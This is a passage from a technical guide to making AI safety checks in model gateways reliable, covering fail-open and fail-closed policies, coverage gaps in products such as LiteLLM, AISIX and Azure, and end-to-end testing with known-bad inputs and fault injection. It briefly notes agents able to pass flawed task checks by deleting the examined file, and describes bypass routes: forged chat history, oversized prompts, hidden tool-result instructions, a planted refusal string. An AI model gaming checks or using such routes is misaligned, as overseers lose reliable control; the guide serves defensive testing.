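Here h is that share, which is one in 10,000 in the first row and about one in 500 in the second. Blocking 500 messages to stop one may be excessive for a filter against insults in a game's chat, but blocking 10,000 may be acceptable for a check on weapons instructions or on an agent that can transfer money.

The expired key has the same ratio as random timeouts, but blocking every request for a day does far more damage than blocking a few thousand scattered ones, because customers can't just try again. A total stoppage is unlikely to last a day, though. If the product instead fails open and nobody notices for two weeks, about 1,400 harmful requests go through unchecked, and more if people learn that the check is down.

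Failing closed lets anyone who can exhaust the check's quota with a flood of requests take the whole product offline. Penserai accepts failing open where a missed action would do more harm than a security bypass, such as in an advisory check on an internal process that must not depend on an outside supplier. It recommends that operators record the reason in the settings file, so later readers can see the choice was deliberate.

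A team can also change its policy as it gains confidence in a check. TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* describes three modes. "Audit" only logs what the check finds. "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks violations but lets content through if the check breaks. "Enforce" blocks content in both cases. TrueFoundry recommends adopting the modes in that order and reserving the last for strict compliance. This protects users from a new and badly tuned check, but a team could easily stop at the middle mode and forget that it fails open.

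### Between open and closed

The simplest alternative is to retry the check. If timeouts are random and independent, one more attempt reduces the failures from 5,000 a day to about 25 (0.5% of 0.5% of a million), so failing closed would block very few requests. But if half of the timeouts come from texts that are always too slow, about 2,500 remain, and deliberately oversized prompts will be among them. Because a retry removes most of the random timeouts, attacks make up a larger share of the requests that still fail, which is another reason to block those requests.

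LiteLLM makes no retries unless the developer asks for them, and allows at most five. Each retry gets the full timeout again, so with a 5-second timeout and one retry, a user may wait 10 seconds for the check alone. LiteLLM retries only when it connects but then loses the check, never after an HTTP error. Guardrails AI, another library, retries its calls to language models in more cases, including after rate limits and service outages, and pauses for up to 60 seconds between attempts. That may suit a batch job, but few people would wait that long in a chat. Retries also can't fix some failures, such as an expired key.

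A team can also keep a simpler backup check, such as a small classifier on its own servers. Suppose the backup catches 70% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. In the second row of the table, it would let through 3 harmful requests a day instead of 10 and block about 100 harmless ones instead of 5,000. The backup only helps if it doesn't share the main check's fault. TrueFoundry's built-in content moderation runs on OpenAI's moderation service, so a team using OpenAI's own moderation integration as the backup would lose both in the same outage.

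When a check breaks, a system can also keep its harmless functions running and block the risky ones. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots controlled by a language model, rejects ordinary actions when its authorisation check fails but still allows a short list of emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force or asking a person for help. A robot that failed closed on every command might be unable to stop. Similarly, a chat assistant could keep answering questions but refuse to send emails or run code. In open mode, Fiddler already lets ordinary messages through when a request exceeds its scan limit, but blocks any unscanned instructions to other software.

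Some content can wait. A product can hold a public post or an outgoing email in a queue until the check recovers, so the user gets a delay instead of a refusal. Live chat can't wait, but the system can save the unchecked messages and run the check on them later. The later check can reveal an account that keeps sending oversized prompts, and it gives the team an estimate of h, the share of harmful content among failed checks. It can't undo a reply that someone has already read. With 5,000 failures a day, people would need to read only the few that the later check flags.

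### Recording every failure

All of these policies depend on knowing how often the check breaks. A program that fails open needs to record each failure, because nothing else distinguishes unexamined content from clean content. LiteLLM writes a critical-level log entry with the request's identifier each time it lets something through after an error. If Fiddler fails but returns a status of 200, the failure won't appear in that log, so the team has to get that count from Fiddler.

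A program that fails closed needs the same record. In closed mode, Fiddler returns "BLOCKED" both for a detector timeout and for a leaked password in a tool call. If the log stores only that result, timeouts will look like dangerous requests. Penserai avoids this with a separate error counter in Acteon that goes up whenever the judging model fails, whether the gateway allows or denies the action.

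The record should therefore keep the missing verdict apart from what the program did about it:

```
{"request": "a81f", "route": "chat", "check": "output filter",
 "verdict": "missing", "fault": "timeout", "action": "passed"}
```

If the team later decides to fail closed, only the last field changes to "blocked", and the team can still compare failure counts from before and after the change.

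## Finding the traffic a check never sees and the flags that stop nothing

A log of failed checks can only record calls that the product made. If a gateway never sends a message to the check, no error appears, and the check still works when someone tests it directly. The product can also call the check, receive a correct flag and display the text anyway. A team has to look for both faults in the software around the check, one route at a time.

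### Three repairs to one gateway

LiteLLM's developers publish their repairs, and three from 2026 involve sound checks that the gateway had connected to the wrong traffic.

LiteLLM lets an operator set checks for a single model. The release notes that introduced this feature, *v1.74.9-stable*, suggest it for a company that runs one model on its own machines and wants to keep personal data away from another hosted elsewhere. In April 2026, the notes for *v1.83.3-stable* listed a fix for these checks, which had not run on replies that the gateway delivered whole rather than streamed. The one-line entry doesn't give a cause, but its wording suggests that streamed replies were unaffected. If so, a developer who tried the check in a chat window, where replies normally stream, would have seen it work, while a nightly job that asked the same model for whole replies would have received them unmoderated.

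Another repair involves Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. A Bedrock guardrail can apply different rules to prompts and replies, so each text goes to Bedrock with a label, INPUT or OUTPUT. For example, a company might let customers type their own names but forbid the model to reveal anyone's. In April 2026, *fix(bedrock_guardrails): use Bedrock OUTPUT source for apply_guardrail when scanning model responses* (shivamrawat1, 2026) reported that LiteLLM labelled non-streamed replies as INPUT. Bedrock applied the rules for prompts, found nothing they prohibit, and returned "NONE" as its action, so the reply went through. Streamed replies took a different code path and had the right label.

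Bedrock had checked the right text against the wrong rules and returned a complete, valid answer, so a strict parser would not have caught the error.

The proposed fix sends the label that matches the direction of the text. An automated reviewer noticed that LiteLLM's existing test for replies supplied an empty list of texts, so it never called Bedrock and could not have exposed the fault. shivamrawat1 then added two tests that check which label the gateway sends. Both use a stand-in for Bedrock, so they can't show whether a customer's output rules block anything.

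The remaining fault affected requests made through the Responses API. This interface stores text in differently named parts from the older Chat Completions interface, and it keeps tool calls and their results as separate items. LiteLLM uses shared code to collect the text from a request and pass it to a check, and that code did not handle the newer format. Eight checks depended on the shared code: AIM, Lakera v2, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety and LiteLLM's own detector for leaked passwords and keys. A team that used Lakera's check with IBM's as a backup would have lost both on this route, even though both suppliers' services were running normally. LiteLLM v1.90.4 fixed the fault by making the code recognise the additional parts and items.

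LiteLLM describes the release as restoring coverage, which suggests these checks worked on the Responses API in some earlier version. None of the three notices gives the number of customers or messages affected. In the last two cases, and probably in the first, the same check worked on a neighbouring route, so a successful test there would have falsely reassured the team.

### The right text without its context

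Some checks need more than the text they are checking. Bedrock can test whether a reply agrees with a reference text and answers the user's question, but only if the caller supplies the reference and the question. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* explains that by default the gateway sends only the reply, so this check never blocks anything.

If the operator sets `contextual_grounding_from_messages: true`, the gateway also sends the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) as the reference and the user's latest message as the question. That works if the system prompt contains the facts. But many products fetch documents during the conversation and insert them elsewhere, such as in a tool result. With this setting, Bedrock would compare the reply with the standing instructions, not those documents. The settings page will correctly list the policy as active, so a developer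 has to inspect the request that the gateway sends to the check to find the mismatch.

### Routes that suppliers exclude

Suppliers document some gaps. Microsoft excludes audio models from its filter. A MuleSoft gateway policy applies Bedrock guardrails to prompts and replies, but it doesn't moderate streamed replies. LiteLLM can pass requests to Bedrock in Amazon's own format, but it doesn't check those requests for attachments.

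API7's gateway, AISIX, has an unusually detailed list of what its checks cover. The following table condenses part of AISIX's *Guardrail Behavior*:

| Content | On the way to the model | On the way back |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | Checked | Checked |
| Image and video generation | Prompt checked | Not checked |
| Speech generated from text | Text checked | Not checked |
| Live sessions, text | Checked | Checked |
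| Live sessions, binary data such as audio | Not checked | Not checked |
| Uploaded and downloaded files | Not checked | Not checked |
| Reasoning (text that some models write before answering) | Checked if the caller sends it back | Not checked |

A developer could easily miss that files go unexamined. AISIX writes a usage record for each file request, but it leaves the guardrail evidence fields empty and doesn't mark the file as unexamined. It also gives no warning when a developer attaches a strict check that fails closed.

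The gap can also extend to batches, which are large sets of prompts that a provider processes together at a lower price. AISIX checks the request that starts a batch, but in OpenAI's batch interface, that request only names a file of prompts that the customer has already uploaded. The provider then processes the prompts on its own servers, so no individual prompt passes through the gateway.

Coverage can also shrink after an upgrade. AISIX used to scan the model's reasoning on three routes as a side effect of how it read replies, but API7 has since stopped this. If a forbidden term appears only in the reasoning, the same rule that used to block the reply now lets it through. This matters most for products that show the reasoning to users.

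A setting can also narrow the check to part of a conversation. Chat programs often resend the whole conversation with every new message, so one old message that breaks a rule can block everything the user sends afterwards. To prevent this, an AISIX operator can choose `latest_turn`, which makes the input check read only what follows the model's last reply, although the older messages still go to the model. Because the user's program supplies that history, someone who writes requests by hand could put a harmful message before an invented model reply, and the check would skip it. A product that keeps the history on its own server does not have this weakness.

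### Filters attached to nothing

Creating a filter and applying it are often separate steps. On Azure, an operator defines a filter configuration and then applies it to a deployment, which is a named installation of a model. If the operator forgets to apply it, Microsoft's default filter stays in force, and the stricter custom filter is saved but unused.

In AISIX, an operator attaches a filter to particular models, teams, keys or environments, and an unattached filter inspects nothing. The software treats this as a valid state, though the dashboard labels the filter "Not attached" and the gateway writes one warning to its log. The dashboard's form attaches a new filter when the operator picks a scope, but a script that creates the same filter through the administration interface has to send a separate request to attach it. If the script omits that request, the filter stays unattached. Deleting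 a model also removes any filter's attachment to it.

Attachments can also cover less than their names suggest. In AISIX, an operator can group several models, and requests to the group go to whichever member is available. A filter attached to one member examines requests that name that model but not requests that reach it through the group. A filter attached to `openai/*` covers every OpenAI model served under that pattern. If an operator later adds a separate entry for `openai/gpt-4o`, requests for that model match the new entry and the old filter no longer applies to them, even if the operator only meant to add a model.

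Even a correctly attached filter may have no effect on some routes. *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* (Klymok, December 2025) describes a custom filter applied to a GPT-4.1 deployment that an agent was using. Klymok tried to trigger every category, both in Microsoft's test page for agents and through the API, and the agent answered normally each time. A Microsoft forum moderator replied that the filter worked in the "Try it out" panel, but that the older agent system might not be enforcing it consistently, and that other users had reported much the same thing. One user's report and a hedged answer don't establish the cause, but the suggested test is still a good way to check for the problem by sending the same text to the deployment directly and then through the agent, and comparing the results.

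### Flags that only go into a log

Like TrueFoundry's audit mode, monitor mode in AISIX only records violations. It labels them `would_block` or `would_mask` and never delays a streamed reply. If a team never switches to blocking, the check finds and correctly counts harmful content but stops none of it.

Some checks can't block anything. Redpanda, which makes software for controlling agents' access to data and models, supports a Bedrock policy that tests replies against formal logical rules. The policy only detects violations, and its findings appear in the trace, a detailed record of the request. A team that sees "policy enabled" on a settings page might reasonably expect it to block replies that break the rules.

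Masking, which replaces sensitive text such as a phone number with a placeholder, has a similar problem. On routes where AISIX forwards requests in a provider's own format, its built-in check for personal data can detect a phone number but can't write the placeholder into the message, so the number reaches the provider unchanged. API7 therefore advises operators to use a blocking rule for anything that must not get out.

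The program that called the check can also lose the flag. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, reports a flag by raising an exception, the same mechanism that Python uses for crashes and outages. The following code would run an agent and switch to a backup model when something goes wrong:

```python
try:
    result = await Runner.run(agent, message)
    answer = result.final_output
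except Exception:
    # The main model is down, so use the backup.
    answer = await ask_backup_model(message)
```

If the input check flags the message by raising an exception, the general exception handler treats it as an outage and sends the same message to the backup model, which may have no checks. The programmer should catch flag exceptions before the general handler does and return a refusal.

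A gateway can cause the same confusion with a status code. Before its April release, LiteLLM returned a 500, the code for a server error, when Google's Model Armor blocked a streamed reply. A program that retries after every server error would have retried after a block, and might eventually have received a version of the reply that passed. The April release changed the status to 400.

### Agents that act before the verdict

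By default, the Agents SDK starts an input check at the same time as the agent. If the check takes half a second and the agent takes ten, the user waits ten seconds instead of ten and a half. *Guardrails*, a page in the SDK's documentation, warns that the agent may already have used tokens and run tools by the time a flag arrives.

For a chatbot without tools, this only wastes money. But suppose someone tells an office assistant to email the customer list to an outside address. The agent calls its email tool after 0.3 seconds, and the check flags the request after 0.5. The program gets its exception and the user sees a refusal, but the email has already gone out. Developers can set `run_in_parallel=False` to make the agent wait for the check to finish, which adds half a second to every request.

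The agent may not stop immediately either. In *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, a bug report on version 0.1.0, adeelmc wrote that OpenAI's traces showed tools still running after the check had raised its exception. The report comes from one user and includes no sample program, so the fault may have been in that user's setup. Waiting for the check to finish before starting the agent avoids the problem either way, because the agent never starts if the check raises an exception.

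The SDK's checks also cover less of an agent system than their names suggest. Input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a receptionist agent passes a question to a researcher agent, which passes its findings to a writer agent, neither kind of check runs for the researcher.

Tool checks can fill part of this gap. They run before and after each call to a tool that the developers wrote as an ordinary function. According to *Guardrails*, they do not apply to handoffs between agents, to the SDK's hosted tools, such as web search and the code interpreter, or to its built-in tools for operating a computer or running shell commands. If the researcher reads a web page with hidden instructions through the hosted search tool, none of the SDK's checks examines that page. A team could replace the hosted tool with its own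 search function and attach a check to that function.

### Flags that arrive after the text is on screen

Streaming makes a chat product feel fast, but a check needs some text before it can judge a reply. The simplest solution is to hold the whole reply until the scan finishes, then show it all at once. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails* gives this as the default for streamed replies.

Azure OpenAI collects the reply in sections, filters each one, and releases it if it passes, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Amazon also holds streamed text back by default when customers use Bedrock directly. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says this adds some delay but is more accurate than the asynchronous alternative.

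Azure customers can choose the Asynchronous Filter instead, which shows text immediately and checks it in the background. Microsoft guarantees that a flag will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, or roughly 170 English words. The stream then stops, but the product has to remove the text the user has already seen.

Other systems check only after the full reply has gone out. Portkey, another gateway, collects the text as it passes, runs the output checks at the end and sends the findings in one extra message. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes these findings as informational, meaning the gateway doesn't block, retry or switch models, even if the operator has configured it to do so for replies that aren't streamed. NeuralTrust also describes its output check on streams through LiteLLM as audit-only, because it runs after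 delivery.

The table below compares these designs for a 3,000-character reply. For illustration, it assumes that the model starts writing after 0.8 seconds and writes 300 characters per second, and that each check takes half a second. The last column assumes a harmful passage at the very start of the reply.

| Design | Example | First words appear after | Waiting time saved | Harmful passage visible before the flag |
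|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | LiteLLM with Bedrock, default | 11.3 s | None | Never |
| Hold pieces of 300 characters | Microsoft's default, with an assumed piece size | 2.3 s | 9.0 s | Never, if one piece is enough to recognise it |
| Show at once, flag within 1,000 characters | Microsoft's Asynchronous Filter | 0.8 s | 10.5 s | Up to about 3.3 s |
| Show at once, check at the end | Portkey | 0.8 s | 10.5 s | 10.5 s |

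Holding each piece of text until it has been checked keeps most of the speed without showing text that the filter would block, so it's a sensible default for a public chatbot. However, it can miss text that is harmful only as a whole. Checking at the end gives the classifier the most context, but the flag comes too late to protect the reader. It is more useful for finding accounts to investigate or keeping a bad reply out of the conversation history.

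LiteLLM can also scan a reply at intervals while it streams. Each scan covers all the text so far, and Amazon charges again for the text already scanned. If a 4,000-character reply were scanned after every 1,000 characters, Bedrock would examine 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and then 4,000 characters. The customer would pay for 10,000 characters, two and a half times the length of the reply.

A late flag only helps if the product is still checking for it. In one of Microsoft's sample streams, another set of findings arrives after the model's last message, which has a `finish_reason` of "stop". A program that stops reading at "stop" would miss those findings. In another sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". One message rates a 991-character stretch as safe in all four standard categories, and the next flags the same stretch as protected material. A program that accepts the first finding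 as final would leave the lyrics on screen.

Portkey sends its guardrail results after the marker that normally ends a stream, so a program that closes the connection at the marker won't receive them. By default, Portkey doesn't send them, because the extra message would break compatibility with OpenAI's format. The checks still run, but developers have to set the header `x-portkey-strict-open-ai-compliance` to `false` to see the results. If Portkey's sample code finds no results, it returns `True`, meaning that every guardrail passed. A developer who copies the sample and forgets the header will therefore get a pass for every reply.

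### A table of what the checks cover

To find these gaps, a team can list every combination of route, direction, content type and check, and record the evidence that each one works. The list of routes should come from traffic records, not memory. The gateway's access log shows which addresses received requests in the past month, and the model provider's bill shows which models the company used. Searching the company's code for the provider's web address may reveal a program that bypasses the gateway.

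Comparing the number of replies with the number of check runs can reveal other gaps. AISIX records timed runs of each guardrail, with its name and whether it ran on the prompt or the reply. If an old phone app received 2,000 replies yesterday and the output check ran on none of them, the check doesn't cover that route. The counts won't always match exactly, because one streamed reply can produce several runs and AISIX does not time some masking by its built-in keyword and personal-data checks.

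Not every kind of evidence is enough to mark a combination as working:

- A settings page shows what someone intended. Klymok's filter was correctly attached on such a page.
- A supplier's documentation is enough to mark a gap, because a supplier has little reason to invent an exclusion. It isn't enough to mark coverage, since a fault may still exist.
- A log entry from the check shows that it ran. Bedrock would have produced one for every mislabelled reply.
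- A known-bad input that the product blocks on the route in question shows that the whole chain works there, at least for that type of harm and that version of the software.

The table below describes an invented furniture shop whose chatbot handles 10,000 messages a day. About 7,000 are typed on the website, 2,000 come from an old phone app, 800 are uploaded documents and 200 are voice recordings. Replies to documents and recordings appear on the website. The shop uses one check for harmful content and another for personal data.

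| Route | Direction | Content | Check | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | To the model | Typed text | Harmful content, set to block | Product refused a known-bad message | Works |
| Website | To the user | Streamed text | Harmful content, runs at the end | Check flagged a known-bad reply, which stayed on screen | Flag has no effect |
| Website | To the user | Streamed text | Personal data, runs at the end | Check flagged an invented customer record, which stayed on screen | Flag has no effect |
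| Phone app | To the model | Typed text | Harmful content, set to block | Product refused a known-bad message | Works |
| Phone app | To the user | Whole text | Harmful content, set to block | App displayed a known-bad reply, and the check's log has no entry | Not covered |
| Phone app | To the user | Whole text | Personal data, set to block | App displayed an invented customer record, and the log says "NONE" | Wrong rules applied |
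| Upload | To the model | PDF | None | Supplier's documentation excludes files | Not covered |
| Voice | To the model | Transcript | Harmful content, set to block | None yet | Unknown |
| Order lookup | From the tool to the model | Text | None | Nobody configured a check | Not covered |

The shop's evidence on harmful content sent to the model covers 9,000 of 10,000 messages, or 90%. This rises to 92% if the voice route passes its test. The figure excludes order lookups because they come from a tool, not from users.

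The two output checks run on the website but can't stop any replies, and neither protects users of the phone app, so the figure for replies is zero. The shop's settings pages would still show both checks as active on the website and the app.

Holding each piece of the website's replies until the checks finish would protect about 8,000 replies a day, including those to uploads and recordings, but would delay the first words by a second or two. Protecting the other 2,000, which go to the phone app, requires two repairs to the gateway, one for the check that doesn't run and one for the wrong label. The shop could also convert uploaded documents to text and check them before they reach the gateway, as API7 recommends for files. This may deserve priority despite affecting only 8% of messages, since the shop currently doesn't check uploads at all.

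Each result should also include the date and the gateway version, because an upgrade or a new model entry can change the result. Repeating the whole table by hand after every change would be tedious, but most rows are simple enough to test automatically.

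## Testing that a check fires on known-bad inputs

A team can test most rows of a coverage table by sending the product a text that a working check must flag and confirming that the product blocks it. Users of antivirus software test it in much the same way, but they shouldn't use a real virus. *Download Anti Malware Testfile*, from the European antivirus research institute EICAR, compares doing so to setting fire to the office dustbin to test the smoke detector. EICAR instead offers a harmless 68-byte file that many antivirus products detect as if it were a virus.

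EICAR also supplies the file inside a zip archive, and inside a zip archive within another, so users can test how deeply their scanner searches nested archives. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* starts downloading the EICAR file as soon as a browser opens the page. If the download succeeds, the protection is badly configured or below the industry's standard.

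AI safety checks need more test inputs than a virus scanner because they judge meaning, in several categories and languages.

### Choosing known-bad inputs and their partners

A known-bad input should be so plainly harmful that a working check flags it every time. If the check misses a borderline text, the team can't tell whether the check is broken or just misjudged that text. The benchmark by Waibl and colleagues is a reasonable source of candidates because its 1,400 test prompts are all clear cases, with 100 in each of 11 harm categories and 300 harmless ones. While the check is known to be working, the team can send it each candidate about twenty times and keep the ones it flags every time.

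Each combination of category, language and route needs at least one known-bad input. The violence classifier may work while the self-harm classifier is down, and a text the check always flags in English may pass when translated. A product with four categories, three languages and five routes has 60 combinations.

The inputs should also be safe to store and share. A request for help with a crime is harmful enough to flag, but it doesn't tell the reader how to commit one, so engineers can keep it with their other test files.

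Each known-bad input needs a known-good partner that resembles it but is harmless. For example:

- Known-bad: "Write a letter telling my neighbour that I'll burn his house down."
- Known-good: "Write a letter telling my neighbour that I'll burn some garden waste on Sunday."

If the check flags both the threatening letter and the harmless one, it may be reacting to the word "burn" or flagging everything. If it flags neither, it may not be working. If it flags only the threat, its verdict at least depends on the text.

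Computer scientists use a similar comparison in model checking, where a program tries to prove that a design obeys a rule. To detect rules that are true for trivial reasons, like the IBM engineers' formulas, the program replaces part of the rule and tries the proof again. In an example from *How Vacuous is Vacuous?*, the rule is that an acknowledgement follows every request. Suppose the program replaces the acknowledgement with an event that can't happen. If it can still prove the rule, no request ever occurs in the design.

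*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) states the general condition. A rule φ that contains a part ψ is vacuous if it stays true whatever replaces that part:

for every x, φ[ψ ← x] is true

Replacing a known-bad text with its harmless partner is a much weaker version of this test, because it tries only one replacement. It would still expose a check like the groundedness detector that returned "false" for every text its user tried.

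Someone other than the check's author should write some of the known-bad inputs. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), a study of automatic checks on AI agents' work, argues that an author who invents the test faults measures only the author's consistency. One of the study's checks was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched for citations with a pattern built from its list of genuine sources, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that wasn't on the list. An author who tested it with a fake case from a familiar law report could have seen it work.

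### Sending them through the whole product

Test inputs should enter the product where users' content does, such as the website's message box, the phone app's API or the upload page. Text sent straight to the classifier doesn't test the rest of the chain.

Medical laboratories have the same problem. A test for an infection can come out negative because the patient is not infected or because the test failed. *Construction and Evaluation of a Novel Internal Positive Control (IPC)* gives expired ingredients and broken equipment as causes of such failures. Laboratories therefore also test a positive control, which must give a positive result, and a negative control, which must not.

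US law generally requires laboratories to run a positive and a negative control each day they use a yes-or-no test on patients' samples. The rules, in eCFR's *Analytic Systems*, also require staff to treat the controls the same way as patients' samples. If a test includes an extraction step, one control must be able to detect extraction errors. Staff may report patients' results only if the controls give the expected results.

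The control has to go through every step, as it does in a good coronavirus test. The virus stores its genes as RNA inside a shell, so the laboratory has to extract the RNA, convert it to DNA and copy the DNA until there is enough to detect. A plasmid, a small ring of DNA, can serve as a control for the copying step, but it needs neither extraction nor conversion. *Key points of technical review*, on the approval of these tests in China, advises manufacturers against plasmids for this reason. A known-bad text sent straight to a moderation service likewise tests only the last step.

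Small differences between test traffic and real traffic can also make the result misleading. For example, NeuralTrust has a detector for malicious instructions hidden in the results of an agent's tools. It examines only messages with the role "tool", so it misses tool results if a program relabels them as "user". To test for this failure, the team should put the known-bad text in a document and have the agent fetch it with its normal tool, because text typed into the chat would not arrive as a tool result.

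NeuralTrust also warns that unless the operator sets `default_on: true` in the LiteLLM gateway, the check runs only on requests that explicitly enable it. A test script that enables the check would keep passing even if the app never did and sent its users' messages unchecked. The safest approach is to run the tests through the app itself, with an ordinary account and production settings.

If an end-to-end test fails, the team can send the same text through the gateway and then directly to the check. If the check flags the text only when called directly, the fault lies in the connection between the gateway and the check.

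### Checking the category, the record and the action

Known-bad inputs are plainly harmful, so the main model will often refuse them even if the check doesn't fire. A test that looks only for a refusal could therefore pass for months while the check is broken, and the team might find out only after switching to a model that refuses less often.

Some services report who refused. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three kinds of refusal from the API for its Claude models:

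- If a classifier stops the reply, the status is 200, the `stop_reason` field contains "refusal", and a further field names the category, such as "cyber".
- If the request fails validation, the status is 400.
- If the model itself declines, the reply is ordinary text.

A test of the classifier should accept only a "refusal" with the expected category. A normal final answer doesn't prove that the classifier failed to fire, because developers can have refused requests retried on another Claude model.

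The category matters because a rule other than the one being tested may have caught the text. If a violent threat also contains an insult, the hate classifier may flag it while the violence classifier is down. A request can also fail for reasons unrelated to its content, such as when a misspelled filter name causes an error on Azure OpenAI.

The test therefore has to compare the screen with the check's log:

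| Log entry for the known-bad input | On the screen | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in the right category, blocked | Refusal | The chain works for this input |
| Flagged in another category, blocked | Refusal | Another rule caught it, and the one under test may be dead |
| Flagged in the right category, passed | Refusal or answer | The flag has no effect |
| Clean | Refusal | The check missed it and the model refused |
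| Verdict missing, passed | Refusal | The check broke and the model refused |
| No entry | Refusal | The check probably never ran and the model refused |

To rule out refusals by the model, the team can replace it in a test copy of the product with a stand-in, a small program that gives every request the same reply, such as "This is the stand-in." If that reply appears, the input check let the message through. Any refusal came from a part of the product other than the model.

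The following Python function tests one input in this way. It assumes that the team has written helper functions to send a message, read the screen and search the log:

```python
STAND_IN = "This is the stand-in."

def run_case(case):
    request_id = send(case.route, case.text)
    screen = read_screen(request_id)
    entry = find_log_entry(request_id, case.check)

    assert entry is not None, "the check left no record"
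    assert entry["verdict"] == case.expected_verdict

    if case.expected_verdict == "flagged":
        assert entry["category"] == case.category
        assert entry["action"] == "blocked"
        assert STAND_IN not in screen
        assert tools_used(request_id) == []
    else:
        assert entry["action"] == "passed"
        assert STAND_IN in screen
```

The `tools_used` line is for agents, which may act before the verdict arrives. To test this, the stand-in has to request a tool call, because a fixed sentence never triggers one. For example, it could ask to email an invented customer list to a mailbox the team controls. If the email arrives, the check was too late, even if the screen shows a refusal.

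NeuralTrust recommends that operators make a similar comparison after installing its check in LiteLLM. A harmless request should leave one "allow" line in the log for the prompt and another for the reply. A jailbreak should leave a "block" line for the prompt and none for the reply, because the gateway never calls the model. If the log contains only prompt lines for harmless requests, the operator hasn't connected the output check. These lines appear only if the gateway's logging level is INFO, so an empty log may just mean that the level is wrong.

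The flag may also have to reach people. Stevens (2015), in *The EICAR Test File*, recommends the file to anyone who doubts that antivirus alerts are reaching the company's central security log. A known-bad input can likewise test whether a safety check's flags arrive, as long as the team labels it as a test so that nobody investigates the account that sent it.

### Testing an output check when the model behaves

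An output check is harder to test, because a well-behaved model won't write the harmful text that the check is supposed to catch. One solution is to add a harmless invented word to the service's blocklist and get the model to write it. If the word is "quartzmarmalade", the tester can ask:

"Write the words quartz and marmalade as one word, with no space."

The blocked word appears only in the reply, so the input check should let the prompt through and the output check should block the reply. This test would have exposed the fault in the Cantonese case, where the blocklist worked on prompts but not on replies. If the model adds a space or a hyphen to the word, the test is invalid and the tester should try again.

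Streamed replies need their own test, because a filter that examines each piece separately would miss a word split between two pieces. For example, the model may send "quartzmarmalade" as "quartz" and then "marmalade".

A blocklist word tests the path to and from the check, but not the classifiers. The violence classifier could be down and "quartzmarmalade" would still trigger a block. To test the classifiers, the tester can send a harmless question and have the stand-in model reply with a prepared harmful text, which the output check should flag in the right category. The free program llmposter can imitate the OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini interfaces, including their streamed replies. With a streamed reply, the tester can put the harmful passage at the start and measure how much of it reaches the screen before the flag arrives.

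Harmful replies are more dangerous to keep than harmful requests because they may contain working instructions. In most categories, a mild text such as a threatening letter is enough to test a check. For the others, Waibl and colleagues share 1,300 pairs of prompts and replies with people they approve. A language model wrote all the replies, and one researcher reviewed only 20 of the 100 pairs in each harm category, so a team should read each pair before relying on it.

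A stand-in for the model works only if the output check runs outside the model supplier's service. On Azure OpenAI, the standard filter runs inside Microsoft's service along with the model, and the customer can't replace one without the other, so the blocklist word is the more practical test.

A supplier can also provide a test signal. In 2025, Anthropic published a string that developers could send as a prompt to trigger a refusal. This let them test whether a program handled refusals correctly without writing a harmful prompt. Anthropic's page no longer mentions the string, and Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that it had stopped working by May 2026.

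Anthropic's page doesn't explain the change, but Frichette describes how people could abuse the string. An attacker could hide it in a support ticket or web page, and a model that later read it would refuse to continue. If the program kept the string in the conversation history, every later message would fail too. A team should keep its own blocklist word secret and, if the service allows it, block it only for test accounts.

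### Breaking the check on purpose

The tests so far cover only a working check. Engineers use fault injection to find out what happens when the check fails. They break a component on purpose and watch the rest of the system.

| Fault | How to cause it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| The check is down | Block its network address | The policy for an unreachable check |
| The check is slow | Delay its reply beyond the deadline | The deadline and any retries |
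| The reply is empty | Have a stand-in for the check return status 200 with no content | The parser |
| The key is wrong | Change one character of the key | Whether a settings mistake counts as an outage |
| A detector inside the check fails | Stop the detector but keep the service around it running | The check's own failure policy |

A team that relies on a supplier's service usually can't stop a detector inside it. The team can instead ask the supplier what the service returns when a detector stops, and have a stand-in send the same reply. If the team skips this fault, its tests won't cover cases like Fiddler's, where the gateway's own policy never applies.

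The delay needs two tests. With a five-second deadline and no retries, a check that takes four seconds should still produce a normal verdict. If the check takes six seconds, the verdict should be missing. If the verdict is also missing in the four-second test, the deadline in use is shorter than the team believes.

During each fault, the tester sends a known-bad input and its known-good partner:

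| Policy | Known-good input | Known-bad input | Log entry for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail closed | Blocked | Blocked | Verdict missing, blocked |
| Fail open | Passed | Passed | Verdict missing, passed |

If the product fails closed, the known-good input is more informative than the known-bad one. A working check would have blocked the known-bad input anyway, so that block could mean that the fault never took effect. If the product fails open, the known-bad input is more informative, because a working check would have passed the known-good input anyway.

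The tester should also confirm that the alarm reaches the person on duty, and note how long it takes. NeuralTrust advises customers who choose to fail open to set an alert on the log line that reports uninspected traffic, because otherwise nobody will notice it. If an alarm goes off only after 100 failures in an hour, the tester has to send at least 100 test messages within an hour to trigger it.

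Afterwards, the tester removes the fault and reruns the normal tests, in case the check hasn't recovered. Similarly, after major maintenance or replacing a critical part, US laboratories must rerun their controls before they test more patients' samples.

The best place to start is a test copy of the product, where no customer can get hurt. But a test copy often has its own keys, settings and alarms, so a check that works there may not work in production. A team can repeat the most important faults in production if it limits them to a test account, because breaking the check for everyone would expose real users if the product fails open.

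Fault injection can also show whether the tests themselves work. With the check switched off and the product set to fail open, every known-bad test should fail. Any test that still passes isn't testing the check. LiteLLM's old test for Bedrock replies would still have passed, because it never called Bedrock.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 faulty checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, all in code that had passed review and shipped. Each passed if what it was supposed to examine was missing, so an agent could pass by deleting the file. The test program should therefore report how many tests it ran, and fail if the number is lower than expected.

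### How many inputs are enough

Suppose a working check flags each known-bad input with a probability of 0.95, although hand-picked inputs should do better. If misses are independent of one another, the chance that a working check misses three inputs in a row is

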